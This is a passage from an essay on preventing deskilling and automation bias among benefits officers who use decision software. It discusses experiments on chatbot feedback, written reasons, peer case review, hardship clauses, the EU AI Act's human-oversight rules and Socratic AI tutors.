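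How often this happens in a benefits office would depend on whether the officer and the computer make the same kinds of mistake. If she gets 40 files in 2,000 wrong each year, the computer gets 8 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong about the same file roughly once in six years. But if her screen shows only the dates that the computer uses, she will tend to miss what it misses, and she will be reassured for no good reason when it agrees with her. She therefore needs to see the whole file when she decides.

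If an officer decides all 2,000 files herself, the computer saves the agency no work and only catches her mistakes. An agency could have time for this with grave decisions, such as stopping a family's only income, or with the 90 practice files. The officer might also put less effort into a first answer that she knows the computer will check, so the agency would have to review first answers from time to time, as well as final decisions.

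### Telling people how they use the machine

Institutions can also leave the machine's help available but make people more aware of how they use it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Against Deskilling* with 704 people in Britain, who worked through ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without help. Four of the five groups had a chatbot, which explained the method by default and gave the full answer only on request.

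Two of those groups also received feedback from a language model after each problem. The feedback covered how they had used the chatbot, what this meant for their own practice, and something to notice in later problems. Two groups, one of which also got the feedback, earned fewer points for correct answers they had taken from the chatbot.

| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without help |
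|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 65% |
| Chatbot | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot and points | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Chatbot users who got feedback asked for fewer answers and averaged roughly 65% on the test, compared with 60% for those who got none. After taking an answer from the chatbot, people took the next one too 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. The evidence is not strong, because both main effects only just passed a statistical test for a change in the predicted direction.

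The group with feedback alone scored about the same as people who practised without a chatbot, so feedback may help people avoid a loss. But Maier and colleagues could not establish that there was a loss to avoid, since the chatbot-only group's score of 62% was not significantly lower than the 65% scored without a chatbot. They suspect their chatbot did little harm because people had to ask it for the answer. Fewer than 40% of the chatbot-only group ever did. In the earlier fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of chatbot users said they had mainly wanted answers.

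This suggests a very cheap measure for the benefits office, which could display "stop payment" only when the officer clicks to see it. The agency could also use its records to tell her at the end of each month how many recommendations she had accepted without opening the file. This might embarrass her into reading more files, or she might just open them without reading them. Points seem less promising, because in the experiment they made people use the chatbot less overall but did not clearly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores.

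This was a single session in which people refreshed their arithmetic, so it provides little evidence about whether monthly feedback would maintain an expert's judgment for ten years.

### Reasons, colleagues and mentors

Agencies often ask officials to give written reasons, which can force an officer to work out why she holds her view. El Tarhouny and Farghaly want medical trainees also to explain how an AI tool influenced them. Writing reasons gives people much more practice at weighing the facts of a case than at noticing them. An officer who has overlooked a hospital letter explaining a missed deadline can still write a good paragraph about why deadlines matter. A language model can also write that paragraph for her in seconds, so an agency that wants her to practise has to ask for a few rough sentences of her own before she sees any recommendation.

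Which decisions need written reasons also affects how often people make exceptions. US federal judges had to justify departures from the sentencing guidelines to appeal courts, which gave them an incentive to stay inside the guidelines. If the benefits officer has to write a page for every waiver and nothing for a refusal, she will probably grant fewer waivers. Requiring reasons for a sample of refusals too would remove some of this pressure and make her look again at files she might otherwise have closed without thinking.

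Discussing cases with colleagues does more to help officers notice important details. Suppose five officers read the same file separately, write down a decision, and then meet. The one who missed the letter will hear about it from the four who found it. This takes each officer perhaps an hour, so the office could do it weekly. The whole office may share a blind spot, as the Dutch officials presumably did when they gave girls smaller grants. Inviting an appeal judge or someone who advises claimants would help, because they meet the people the office has refused.

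Newcomers have no skill to maintain yet, so they need something more. An agency could have recruits work without recommendations for their first year, next to an officer who learned the job on paper files. The recruit would read a file first and say what she saw, and the older officer would tell her what she had missed. The agency could also write down the cues that its best officers use, as researchers did with the neonatal nurses. Both measures are slow and take up the time of highly paid, experienced officers, and both have to start before those officers retire.

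Teachers can fall behind as well. El Tarhouny and Farghaly point out that medical trainees often know more about the technology than the staff who supervise them. An experienced officer who does not understand what the software does with a letter may be able to teach a recruit to read files well, but not to recognise which files the software is likely to get wrong.

### Permission to make an exception

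These measures will do little good if the rules leave no room for exceptions. An officer who can't waive the deadline has no practical reason to look for a hospital letter, and practising on planted files would only teach her what she is not allowed to do. In 2020, after the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch parliament added a hardship clause to the general law on income-related benefits. It lets the authorities depart from the rules when applying them would be seriously unfair.

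Letting people make exceptions can work quickly, as it did when the Supreme Court allowed federal judges to depart from the sentencing guidelines. But those judges still met the defendants. In an automated agency, a hardship clause does not bring the woman in hospital to anyone's attention, and it may mainly help claimants who know about it and are well enough to ask.

Staff can also be punished for using discretion they officially have. Omeljančiuk and colleagues note that a hospital may penalise a doctor for overriding medical software, even when its designers left her free to do so, because overriding it takes extra time and tests. In a benefits office, a manager who counts closed cases discourages exceptions in the same way. The agency could exclude files in which an officer makes an exception from that count, or count a refusal that a tribunal reverses as heavily against the office as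 an unjustified waiver. Either change would be inexpensive and would help officers who recognise an exception but are afraid to act on it.

More discretion also gives officials' prejudices more influence. Yang's estimates of wider racial gaps among newer federal judges are uncertain, but they are a good reason for an agency to check who gets its waivers. Officers who excuse late forms from articulate people and refuse the same excuse from others are practicing favoritism instead of good judgment.

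### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, including systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the makers of these systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Under *Article 26*, the agency that uses the system must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them.

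These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for AI used for benefits and similar purposes, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already use comply. The regulation also softened a duty that already applies. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough, but no longer have to ensure that they do.

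The Act may not cover the benefits officer's software. According to its preamble, it excludes software that only carries out rules people have written, and a program that compares a date with a deadline does only that. Many of the Dutch systems that replaced officials' discretion worked in the same way. People can lose practice at judging cases even when the program that decides them is very simple, so a law about AI will miss some of the problem.

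Even where the Act applies, it does not require anyone to practise. An officer could know about automation bias and have an override button, yet be unable to tell which cases call for an override. Omeljančiuk and colleagues object that the rules are procedural and do not specify what an override is supposed to protect. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on AI providers and does too little about how design and context cause the bias. Awareness of the bias is probably the weakest of the Act's safeguards, since many people in the trolley experiment did not notice that the advice had influenced them.

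The European Commission has to publish guidelines on both articles, and the word "competence" is broad enough that it could advise agencies to test overseers regularly with the system off. The Act is already stricter about remote biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before an organisation acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt. Having two people separately review every benefit refusal would be expensive, but it might be worth it for the most serious refusals, particularly if neither reviewer had seen the system's answer.

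### A chatbot that asks questions

AI might also teach people to judge better. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant that would question its user as Socrates did. It would ask what she means by a word, point out a missing fact or a gap in her logic, and leave the conclusion to her. Lara and Deckers rejected an AI that makes moral decisions for people, and they wanted more than an adviser that applies a person's existing values for her.

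The benefits officer might type "stop payment", and the assistant would ask what the deadline is for. It might then ask whether anything in the file explains the delay, and whether she would decide the same way about a man who was nursing his dying father. This is the right sort of exercise on Hills's account of moral understanding, because the officer has to find the reasons and apply them to a new case herself.

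Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels accept much of this but doubt that one assistant is enough. In *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) they argue that people are still working out the answers to moral questions, so nobody should build a machine as if the answers were known. They propose several AI mentors, each trained in a different moral tradition, whose advice would conflict. A Stoic mentor and a Buddhist one might give the officer different reasons for mercy, and she would have to decide what she thought of each. This would make it harder for her to defer, though she could still pick a favourite mentor and follow its advice.

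Seo and colleagues came closest to testing the idea. In their study, students became more ethically sensitive after a discussion that included several AI participants. The result is encouraging, but a single session can't show how long the gain would last, or whether those students would find an important letter in a dull file. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which people train with a Socratic chatbot for weeks and then judge unfamiliar moral cases without it.

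Some evidence comes from research on judging facts. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a 2026 study in which 67 people spent four weeks deciding whether news items were real. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15 percentage points. About a quarter felt they were improving. People tended to do better on their own later if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, although the questions slowed them down. The same was true of "deep probing", in which the chatbot gently steered people away from wrong answers. These are associations from a small study with only about 50 news items, so they don't establish that the questions caused the better results.

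Steering people towards the right answer is also harder to defend when the question is moral, because whoever builds the tutor has to decide what counts as a mistake, whereas a news photograph is either genuine or fake. A tutor that asks "Have you considered how unfair this is to people who met the deadline?" is giving advice in the form of a question. Since people often fail to notice that a chatbot has influenced them, an agency could end up training all its officers in one company's moral views. It would be safer to have the tutor ask only about facts and reasons that officers themselves had missed in earlier cases.

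The officer might also come to depend on the questions. If the assistant always asks about the reason for the delay, she will look for the letter each time, but only because it prompted her. Ferdman says a good mentor knows when to step back, so the assistant should ask less as she improves. On some days it should ask nothing, and those would be good days to plant a file.

Language models could write thousands of such files, so officers would not keep seeing the same exceptions. But a model will tend to describe hardships that models can recognise, and officers most need practice with the ones models miss. Real letters from claimants whom the system has failed would make better material, and the agency can get them only by continuing to look for those people.
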